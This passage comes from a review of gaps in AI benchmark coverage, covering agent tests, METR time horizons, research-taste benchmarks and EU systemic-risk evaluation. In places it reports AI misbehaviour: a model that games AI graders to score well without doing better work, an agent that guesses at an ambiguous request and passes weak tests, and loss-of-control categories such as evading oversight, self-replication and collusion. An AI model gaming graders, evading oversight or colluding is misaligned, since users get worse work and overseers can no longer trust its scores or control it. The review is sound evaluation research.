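The smallest numbers in the table are unreliable, because three of the 15 benchmarks in the matrix differ from those listed in the paper's main text. The list has Ask or Assume?, OSWorld-Human and WebVoyager where the matrix has three benchmarks with strong scores for security. OSWorld-Human measures efficiency, and Ask or Assume? is about asking, which is a control decision. With the listed set, efficiency would presumably have one strong benchmark instead of none, control decisions three instead of two, and security one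 instead of four. Tool use would still be far ahead of everything else. The scores are also the two researchers' own judgments, which no independent coder checked.

### A patch that passes although the agent should have asked

Suppose a shop's programmers receive the request "Leave inactive customers out of the monthly mailing." The database records the date of each customer's last purchase and whether their account is closed, and "inactive" could refer to either. An agent given the task takes the word to mean closed accounts, changes one line and submits the patch.

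The tests contain two customers, one who bought a kettle last week and one who closed her account three years ago and has bought nothing since. Both interpretations give the right result for both customers, so the patch passes. But the shop meant customers who had bought nothing for a year, and the next mailing goes to 4,000 people the shop did not want to contact.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, scores whether a patch resolves the issue. Under that kind of scoring, the agent gets full marks even though it should have asked before acting. A third test customer, with an open account but no recent purchase, would expose the wrong guess, but the failure would look like a coding error even though the code does what the agent intended.

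An agent that asks a question may even score worse. If the benchmark has nobody to answer it, the agent may never submit a patch, and then it scores zero.

In *Ask or Assume?*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave agents someone to ask about missing details in coding tasks. They report that selective asking raised the share of resolved issues from 61.2% to 69.4%. This shows that good questions help, but that share doesn't measure how many questions were needless. A fuller test would mix, say, 50 ambiguous requests with 50 clear ones and report both missed and needless questions. An agent that always asks would then do perfectly on the ambiguous requests and fail the clear ones.

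Filling the gap with a multiple-choice test would be risky, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri's own experiment shows. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write 684 short situations, each with one correct decision. With the six options in the prompt, seven of eight models, mostly small ones, chose correctly 87% to 95% of the time. But picking "ask" from a list is much easier than thinking of it halfway through a coding task. In a related exercise, models had to name the mistake in a record of an agent's actions. When the researchers removed the list of possible mistakes, agreement with the correct labels fell by 14 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of that drop may come from the step that converted free answers into labels, which was not validated.

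### Conversations, memory and groups of agents

At least three of the 15 benchmarks in the matrix involve a dialogue with a user: API-Bank, τ-bench and ToolSandbox. The last two include a simulated user who responds to the agent. They are also the only two with a strong score for control decisions, which makes sense because an agent can hardly ask or confirm anything without a user to respond.

τ-bench also reports how often an agent succeeds several times in a row on the same task. In the snapshot that Mazaheri and Mazaheri used, the top score was 0.70 for one attempt and 0.56 for four. If every attempt were an independent 70% chance, four successes in a row would happen only 24% of the time, so the failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. The ranking of models also changed between the two scores, which a single attempt would have hidden.

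*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 138 tasks in which a simulated user responds to unsatisfactory work. For example, if the work meets six of ten requirements, the user names the other four and explains why each failed. The team compared this feedback with explanations that experts had written for the same failures, and it scored 4.69 out of 5 for consistency. But the experts also had the list of requirements, whereas a real customer is more likely to write "this isn't what I wanted". The team reported pass rates after at most two rounds of feedback, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether an agent will remember an instruction forty messages later.

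Memory across sessions has even less coverage. A parent might tell an assistant in March that her son is allergic to nuts, then ask it in June to order a birthday cake. A test of this needs two sessions and, ideally, an outdated fact that the assistant should no longer use, such as an old address. ToolSandbox has the only strong score for memory and state, but it got that score for tasks in which the agent's actions change the state of the system, so it may not test memory across sessions. Outside the audit, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of long-horizon agents, describes a framework called ELL with a benchmark for agents that keep learning from one task to the next.

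AgentAtlas has no axis for groups of agents. The 43-benchmark collection has a "social" category with two entries, Sotopia and STSS, which contain 3,900 of the 72,342 tasks, or about 5%. Nine of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks in an earlier review were mainly about several agents working together, so safety researchers seem to have done more here than people who test capabilities. Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite a collection of 1,600 records of multi-agent systems at work, which people labelled with 14 kinds of failure. Developers of capability tests could use those labels to score how a group fails as well as whether it finishes.

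### Which jobs the tasks come from

Agent benchmarks also concentrate on certain kinds of work. Wang and colleagues found that most of the effort goes into computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment, and mainly into programming.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the mismatch because total employment includes roofers and cooks, whose work software agents mostly can't do, so the figures for office work are more informative. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and accounts for 0.7% of the examples, while legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%.

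The same happens with skills. Two activities, getting information and working with computers, dominate the examples but account for less than 5% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each skill by its importance to each job. Skills for dealing with other people are largely absent from the examples, which is consistent with the shortage of organizational conditions in prominent benchmarks.

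If a single example counts as coverage, the benchmarks cover 85.4% of the listed skills and 56.5% of the listed job domains.

The researchers suspect that convenience explains much of the pattern, since developers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check. Programming also has a stronger claim to attention than its share of jobs suggests, because people in many other occupations use the software that programmers write.

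### How failures change as tasks get longer

Most agent benchmarks report a success rate without deliberately varying the length of the tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made tasks progressively longer and tracked what went wrong. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They collected more than 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

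One paper measures a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so repeated failures don't make a short task count as a long one. Finding and buying headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight actions. The paper lengthens operating system and database tasks by inserting steps that the agent can't skip, such as permission checks. It lengthens website and robot tasks by joining several separate tasks into one.

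A language model then sorted the failures into seven types:

- missing a change in the environment
- misunderstanding the instruction
- making a false assumption
- planning badly, such as deleting a backup before the data has finished moving
- letting earlier mistakes build up
- running out of memory for the task's history
- forgetting a constraint

As tasks grew longer, success rates fell and failures of planning and memory became dominant. A suite of short tasks could therefore include all seven types of failure and still provide little evidence about the ones that cause the most trouble in longer tasks.

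Success rates fall on longer tasks partly because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the task fail, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it completes 61% of the hundred-step tasks. Measuring how often agents recover from mistakes could therefore reveal more about long tasks than another test of individual steps.

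The way the tasks were lengthened may explain part of the shift. Joining three separate jobs together gives the agent more to keep track of, so more memory failures are to be expected. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would not count every such combination as a longer task. In its view, a thousand separate one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do them in parallel.

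The labels are also fairly uncertain. On a set of 40 runs, the human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.61, while the language model agreed with the human labels at 0.84. The models tested are now old, so the change in the types of failure is more interesting than the lengths at which the models broke down.

Other benchmarks are hard to compare on task length because they seldom report it in a common unit. *The Horizon Gap* checked about 15 well-known agent benchmarks and found that only GAIA gave clear figures for how long its tasks take people. SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld gave none.

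A benchmark's reported length can depend on the unit being counted. AgencyBench reports an average of 90 tool calls, compared with 26.8 for the Toolathlon benchmark. But the 90 calls cover a scenario of about four tasks, or roughly 21 calls per task. Counting the whole scenario is defensible because later tasks build on earlier ones, but a reviewer who codes individual tasks would rank Toolathlon as longer.

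### METR's time horizons

METR avoids counting steps by measuring length in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as the human time *t* rises. The curve has the form

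*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where β controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. With β = 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

By early 2026 the suite had too few difficult tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR employee Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little evidence to set an upper limit on the estimate.

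The choice of statistical method also started to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

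Multiplying a task's length by ten doesn't always increase its difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Adding more tasks in the 2-to-30-minute range would enlarge the suite but add little coverage.

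### When models outgrow a test

Saturation can make a covered area unmeasured again, even if all its tests remain in the suite. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are 20 tasks that each take people four hours. By the formula above, with β = 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would solve about 18 of them and a model with an 80-hour horizon about 19, which is barely enough to distinguish the two. On 20 tasks of 40 hours each, they would solve about 10 and 13.

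A gap map would show "long tasks" as covered in both cases. To catch the change, reviewers need to record the range of difficulty over which a test still separates current models, with the date. Other agent benchmarks may need the same treatment. AgentAtlas reports that top scores rose from 12.2% to 82.6% on OSWorld and from 14.4% to 74.3% on WebArena between 2024 and 2026. Part of the rise comes from better software around the models and from repeated attempts. A benchmark that no longer separates models by success rate may still separate them by another measure, such as how many steps they take. When OSWorld-Human compared agents' steps with the shortest route a person would take, a score of 42.5% fell to 17.4%.

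METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks should take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

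METR's suite therefore has long enough tasks to measure the newest models again, but it may soon fall short. At that rate, 40 hours in November 2026 would become 160 hours, a working month, by the end of June 2027. Timing people on such tasks also takes a lot of work. Having three people complete each of 50 forty-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work for one person. Cotra noted that the longest tasks in the earlier suite were already more likely to have estimated rather than measured times, and the problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

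Longer tasks also don't make a suite more like ordinary work. METR describes its original tasks as self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and compares their difficulty to what a new hire with little context would face. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolated horizon at 80% success is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate for real research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

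The size of that gap is uncertain. The 26.7 hours is projected from a general index of AI capabilities, not measured by METR, and when Naam matches the same models on both sides, the ratios drop to 33 and 41. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the companies' figures. Still, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, so even a suite with long enough tasks can leave much of everyday work unmeasured.

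## Abilities that are hard to turn into a test

METR can extend its suite by paying people to do longer tasks. For some abilities, money is not enough, because a benchmark needs a task someone can state, an answer someone can check, and runs cheap enough to repeat for every new model. Fixing a bug in a program usually meets all three conditions. For each ability in the table, at least one of them is hard to meet.

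| Ability | Hardest condition to meet | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgment | Checking the answer | Choosing between two projects when the team will only ever carry out one |
| Tacit skill | Stating the task | A nurse sees that a patient looks wrong but can't explain how |
| Open-ended creation | Checking the answer | A children's story, which has no correct version |
| Learning over months | Affordable repetition | Getting better at a job between January and June |
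| Knowing one's own limits | Stating the task without giving the answer away | Noticing halfway through that a plan isn't working |

Tacit skill is hard to test because a prompt that lists the signs a nurse responds to removes the hard part of the task, which is noticing them. Only two of the 522 prominent benchmarks that Barres and colleagues coded include tacit knowledge.

Learning over months is hard to test because a developer may well replace a model before a six-month trial ends. EdgeBench, a shorter test from ByteDance described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* (2026), uses tasks selected because older and newer models do about equally well on them at the first attempt, then measures how quickly each model improves. This tests learning from repeated attempts, but not whether an assistant remembers in June what a colleague corrected in January.

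Knowing one's own limits is easier to test than it looks. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three models from late 2025 to build a web page for practicing chess positions where the player can checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for the board but often invented impossible positions, and never checked them with the chess software they had already loaded. A computer can score these failures automatically. But adding "check each position" to the prompt might fix the page, and the test would then no longer show whether a model notices the need to check without being told.

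Testing whether a model's stated confidence is accurate also takes many questions. If a model is 99% sure of each of 100 answers, it should get about one wrong. A model that is right only 97% of the time would get about three wrong, which is hard to tell from bad luck.

### TASTE: choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark for research judgment that uses expert opinion in place of a correct answer. It tests whether models can pick the AI safety proposal that experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defenses that score well on a benchmark fail against new attacks. Most of the questions were inferred from proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic.

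Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them assessed each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. In a comment on *TASTE*, a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

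The team then kept only pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

To estimate how well a person would do, Baig and colleagues compared these answers with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the answer. The scores matched the answers on 77% of the 85 pairs that allowed a comparison, and on 83% of the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

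The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. All the others scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, the standard error for a model guessing at random is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. When Fable 5 scored proposals one at a time, its accuracy also rose with effort, from 46% to 58%. This is some evidence of real skill, but those scores come from the same 92 pairs.

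Fable 5 was right on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). About 51 of those were among the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions (69%), so it must have been right on only about 4 of the other 18, where guessing would average 9.

In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Researchers and models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered it, but the models did so anyway. When the team removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Part of the gap between models and people therefore arises because the models didn't follow the instructions, not because they judge research poorly.

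### What agreement with experts can show

The 77% applies to clear cases. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with their colleagues only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a minimum gap between scores raised it further.

Recordings of the discussions help explain why experts disagree. About 37% of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal or did not know about earlier work, or because the text or its relation to the question was unclear. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Experiments could eventually settle the disagreements about facts, but there may be no right answer to how much weight each criterion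 deserves.

A model that scored 77% could still be useful to a team that has 200 proposals, has time to read only 20, and needs a first selection. But the score would not show that the selected projects lead to better research. If the experts' labels are right 80% of the time, a perfect judge would score 80%, while a model that copied every expert mistake would score 100%.

Models can also agree more often with researchers' choices without judging the research any better. When Baig and colleagues showed them examples of researchers' earlier choices, the models often looked for techniques that a particular researcher seemed to like.

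In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) give a model the goal and current results of a project, ask it to choose what to do next, and compare its choice with the direction the human authors wrote down. To avoid treating the expert as correct, they report separately how often the model agrees with that direction, how often it consistently prefers a different one, and how often its choice is unstable. Models that diverged often chose to scale up or generalize the work. A consistent preference for a different direction is worth showing to an expert, who may decide it has merit, whereas an unstable choice is mostly noise.

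### Cognitive dark matter

Mineault and colleagues argue that the abilities AI lacks belong to what they call *cognitive dark matter*, functions of the human brain that shape behavior but are hard to infer from behavior alone. AI models learn mainly from text, images and other traces of what people did, which seldom record how those people thought. A published proof, for example, leaves out the weeks its author spent on a failed approach.

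Their list has six areas: metacognition, cognitive flexibility (changing strategy when the old one stops working), lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (forming a new explanation for observations), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

To see whether developers test such functions, the researchers collected all 37 benchmarks from the launch documents of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took their list of functions from an existing classification with three levels. Level 1 contains functions that AI has largely mastered, such as language comprehension. Level 2 contains those with partial progress, such as planning, and level 3 contains those that AI research has rarely explored, such as empathy. GPT-5.2 labeled each benchmark with the functions it tests, and the benchmark was assigned the highest level among them. The researchers repeated this 50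 times to see whether the labels were stable.

Nearly all the benchmarks came out at level 2. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and the customer-service test τ²-bench.

The scoring rule was generous, since a single level 3 function was enough to put a benchmark at level 3. The shortage in these three launches is probably real, but it is less surprising than it sounds, for reasons the 50 runs don't address. Functions are at level 3 because AI research has rarely explored them, so the definition nearly guarantees a shortage of tests. Some of the 12 functions at that level, such as autonomic regulation (the control of heartbeat and similar processes), make no sense for a language model. Abductive reasoning is missing from the classification, so even an excellent test of it would have had to be counted as a test of something else.

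Borrowing tests from psychology would fill only some of these gaps. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that such tests tend to be short and have probably appeared in training data. A model can pass a well-known test of understanding other minds by recognizing the pattern. Making tests that are valid for both people and AI requires careful work by experts, which is too slow for a company that wants to assess each new model.

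Prunty and colleagues instead have a language model label existing benchmark questions on 18 cognitive capabilities, from 0 (not needed) to 5 (needed to a very high degree). The labels could reveal that a question from a coding test also relies heavily on working memory. But if no existing question makes a particular demand, labeling can't create one that does.

### Do unmeasured abilities improve more slowly?

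Mineault and colleagues argue more broadly that progress concentrates where training data and metrics are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. But nobody can tell whether an unmeasured ability has stalled without measuring it. Researchers can get around this by building a new test and running older models on it, since developers can't have optimized those models for a test that did not exist.

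The two newest tests of this kind give mixed support for the thesis. On TASTE, models released between October 2025 and August 2026 show no clear improvement, even though some of them were among the best at agentic tasks. That fits the thesis, although the margin of error is about 10 points per model. The EdgeBench results fit less well, because newer agents learn much faster than older ones, and they became faster before ByteDance published the test. Learning after deployment is close to lifelong learning, one of the six areas that should have stalled according to the thesis.

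ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast progress can be once a test exists. R&D World reported that all the leading models scored below 1% when it came out earlier in 2026. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. But developers already had two earlier versions to practice on, so this ability was largely being measured before. GPT-6 Astra was also much better than its predecessors at many other things.

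Mineault and colleagues use METR's data as evidence that models' ability to notice and repair mistakes has stalled. They divide a model's 80% time horizon by its 50% horizon. The ratio would be about 0.32 if errors occurred at a constant rate. It has stayed near 0.2 since GPT-4, while the 50% horizon grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The ratio for people is about 0.04, which the researchers link to the human ability to notice and repair mistakes.

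That interpretation is doubtful. The people in METR's data had a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes, so a ratio of 0.04 puts their 80% horizon at about four minutes, which hardly suggests superior self-monitoring. A group that mixes experts with people who give up early could produce the same ratio.

Even a strong correlation between tests and progress would not prove that tests cause progress. Abilities with checkable answers are easier to test and also easier to train, because developers can use the same check to reward the model during training. Developers may also build tests mainly for abilities they already plan to improve.

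An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would write tests for 20 abilities that are about equally easy to check, publish ten of the tests at random and keep the other ten secret. They would then run models from before and after publication on all 20. Suppose the gain per model release goes from 4 points to 12 on the published tests, and from 4 to 9 on the secret ones. The effect of publication is

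(12 − 4) − (9 − 4) = 3 points per release

and the other 5 points of the increase would have happened anyway. New questions on the same ten abilities would then show whether the 3 points reflect better abilities or just practice on the published questions.

Mineault and colleagues propose a different experiment, which would collect about 500 hours of brain and behavioral data from people and train models on it. This would test their thesis's claim about training data, but not its claim about metrics.

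### Substitutes and their costs

When no automatic check exists, evaluators can ask experts to grade the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. Experts have to repeat this kind of grading for every new model. Evaluators can reuse TASTE's labels, but producing them took at least 90 hours of researchers' time (nine batches of questions, each taking four researchers two and a half hours), or about an hour per pair.

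Comparing two pieces of work is often easier than scoring one, but it doesn't show whether either is good, since one of two bad proposals still wins. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes how Anthropic compared the next steps that AI proposed in real research sessions with what the researchers had done. Claude Opus 4.7's step came out better in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. These results are much more impressive than those on TASTE, but choosing the next step in a project is a smaller decision than choosing the project.

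Long open-world trials come closest to real work. In the CRUX project, agents attempt messy tasks such as producing AI research from start to finish. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. The drawback is the small number of trials. If reviewers see three papers and reject them all, the true acceptance rate could still be above 50%, so the reviewers' comments are more informative than the count of rejections.

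Another substitute is to compare a model's output with what happens later. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the research community but rarely arrived at its concrete approaches. This scoring penalizes a brilliant idea that nobody else had, so experts also reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them. The ideas that no human paper shared got the lowest ratings, which suggests that most of them were weaker.

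The choice of outcome matters too. *TastyBench* (2025) asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations, a measure its developers suspect is flawed. A model trained on the later papers may also recall the outcome instead of predicting it. In the comments on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, one developer of such a test describes a check for this that gives the model only a paper's title and authors and asks it to recall as many details as it can.

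Finally, evaluators can watch how models perform in ordinary use. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) gathers users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and finds them mostly negative. He considers the model brilliant at very hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. Such reactions can reveal faults that no benchmark covers, but the people who post them are not a random sample, and they seldom give the same task to two models.

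### A growing chasm, or a delay?

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but their first trials suggest that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

Others expect the gap to close. Baig and colleagues think future models could match researchers on TASTE, and the blog post about Anthropic's comparison predicts that AI will master taste too. Better proxies would help, because once a problem has a score, AI agents can work on raising that score by themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix specific alignment failures in small models, using a benchmark to judge what worked. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and tried to raise the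 score over many rounds. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) recommends building many more such benchmarks for safety research, but accepts that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

The evidence for a gap is good, but the evidence that it is growing is much weaker. To show growth, somebody would have to test several generations of models on both kinds of task. CRUX has reported only its first results on AI research, and TASTE is too small to detect a modest trend. On the Remote Labor Index, where AI systems attempt real freelance projects, the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, so AI systems are improving quickly on at least some messy work.

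The line between checkable engineering and open-ended research is also blurry. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on choices that come up during long tasks. The models averaged about 51% accuracy on both types of research choice, but 58% on one type of engineering choice and 36% on the other.

How well graders can measure these abilities depends largely on whether they improve faster than models learn to exploit them. Mowshowitz says that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at optimizing for what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. A developer can check for this by training a model against an AI grader and then having experts do a blind comparison of its work with the earlier version's. If the grader's scores rise but the experts see no improvement, the model has learned to get higher scores without doing better work.

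### Who chose the problem?

AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), who had not yet covered the proof in detail, mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it came via Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859. Mathematicians had long agreed that it was among the most important open problems, so the AI did not have to work out that it was worth proving.

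Mathematics benchmarks also don't measure the ability to pose interesting questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult problems. Because people selected those problems in advance, a model could score 100% without posing an interesting question itself.

Some tests of research taste do not cover the choice of problem. *TasteVal* (2026), for example, compares how efficiently AI systems and human experts use computing power when they run experiments on fixed problems.

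Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, mention analyses that put AI's experimental research taste above a human expert baseline. Their own test, which includes the choice of question, compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist, and its results look quite different. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

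In a similar test for mathematics, 20 mathematicians could each pick the most promising question from a mixed list of 100 open questions, 50 from models and 50 from other mathematicians, and spend a month working on it. They would not know where any question came from. The test would take 20 months of expert work to produce 20 choices.

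## Coverage of dangerous capabilities and loss of control

Since August 2025, EU law has required companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess their "systemic" risks, so missing tests of dangerous capabilities are also a problem for regulators. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the four risks that developers should always assess under the EU's Code of Practice: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over autonomous models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents.

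The Code also lists 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to invent facts, that can contribute to these risks. *Bench-2-CoP*, from August 2025, used these 22 entries as its reference list.

### Counting questions against the EU's list

The Bench-2-CoP team chose six benchmarks that developers often cite in model cards:

- MMLU, with 115,700 exam questions
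- BBQ, with 58,492 questions about social stereotypes
- CommonsenseQA, with 10,962 questions about everyday knowledge
- BIG-Bench Hard, with 6,511 reasoning problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 expert-level questions
- TruthfulQA, with 790 questions about common misconceptions

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each of the 194,955 questions with every capability and propensity it seemed to test. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities). The sample is too small to establish error rates for rare categories.

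Five of the 22 entries had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replicating or self-improving, doing AI research and development, colluding with other AI systems, and failing to coordinate with them. Autonomy had 5 questions, CBRN capabilities had 17, and offensive hacking had 31.

The choice of benchmarks almost guarantees the zeros. All six consist of questions with short answers, which cannot show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The team chose these six to compare what the Code calls for with the evidence developers commonly publish. Six is a small number even for that purpose, since Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in one year's release announcements.

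### Why the headline figures changed

The first version of Bench-2-CoP reported that 53.7% of the questions tested hallucination and 28.9% tested discriminatory bias. A later summary gives 61.6% for hallucination and puts "lack of performance reliability" second, at 31.2%. The difference comes only from the weighting, since the counts for each benchmark reproduce both sets of figures almost exactly.

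| Propensity | Share of all questions | Average of the six benchmarks' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Lack of reliability | 18.6% | 31.2% |

When each benchmark counts equally, bias's share falls and reliability's share rises. BBQ supplies nearly all the questions about bias, and its weight drops from 30% to a sixth. The combined weight of BIG-Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam rises from less than 5% to a third, and almost three quarters of the questions in each have the reliability label.

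The shares also depend on what counts as part of a benchmark. MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, but the total of 115,700 matches the full public download, which includes almost 100,000 practice questions from other datasets. Without those practice questions, bias would overtake hallucination as the largest category in the first column. The five zeros would stay zero under any weighting, so they are the more dependable result.

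### What the labels let through

Many of the labels are very generous. A wrong answer to a factual MMLU question counts as hallucination, although the cause may simply be a lack of knowledge. Of the 9,502 questions labelled as testing the ability to process several modalities, 6,649 come from MMLU, which is all text, with things like diagrams described in words.

The labels for Humanity's Last Exam look even stranger. The model labeled 1,852 of its questions as tests of hallucination and 1,852 as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Difficult academic questions can hardly reveal such a tendency. Because the counts match, the model probably gave both labels to the same questions.

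The team used these labels to calculate totals for the four systemic risks. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities belong to which risk, so the team matched them by hand and added up the questions for each risk.

| Systemic risk | Questions credited to it | Questions on the most relevant entries |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
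| CBRN | 3,396 | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 31 on autonomy, self-reasoning or power-seeking |

Manipulation appears to have 88.2% coverage because the total includes all the questions about hallucination and bias. Most of the 844 questions for loss of control are labeled "misalignment", and those are mainly exam questions about ethical theories, which a model can answer correctly and still lie to users.

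Vanschoren looked at specialist tests and came to nearly the opposite ranking. Cybersecurity testing is "quite mature", with suites such as Meta's CyberSecEval, while tests of manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. This ranking is a better guide to what evaluators can measure, because it doesn't count a bias question as a test of manipulation. But some of Vanschoren's examples fit their categories only loosely. The only one for loss of control is METR's time horizon, and a model could have a long horizon and still do exactly what people tell it.

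### Do specialist tests fill the empty cells?

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a review of 40 agent-safety benchmarks, describes public tests for three of the five empty entries, and METR has tests for a fourth.

| Entry with no questions in Bench-2-CoP | Public tests that address it |
|---|---|
| Evading human oversight | SHADE-Arena, AgentMisalignment |
| Replicating or improving itself | RepliBench, part of PropensityBench |
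| AI research and development | METR's RE-Bench and newer research tasks |
| Colluding with other AI systems | ColludeBench, Colosseum |
| Failing to coordinate with other AI systems | None mainly about this |

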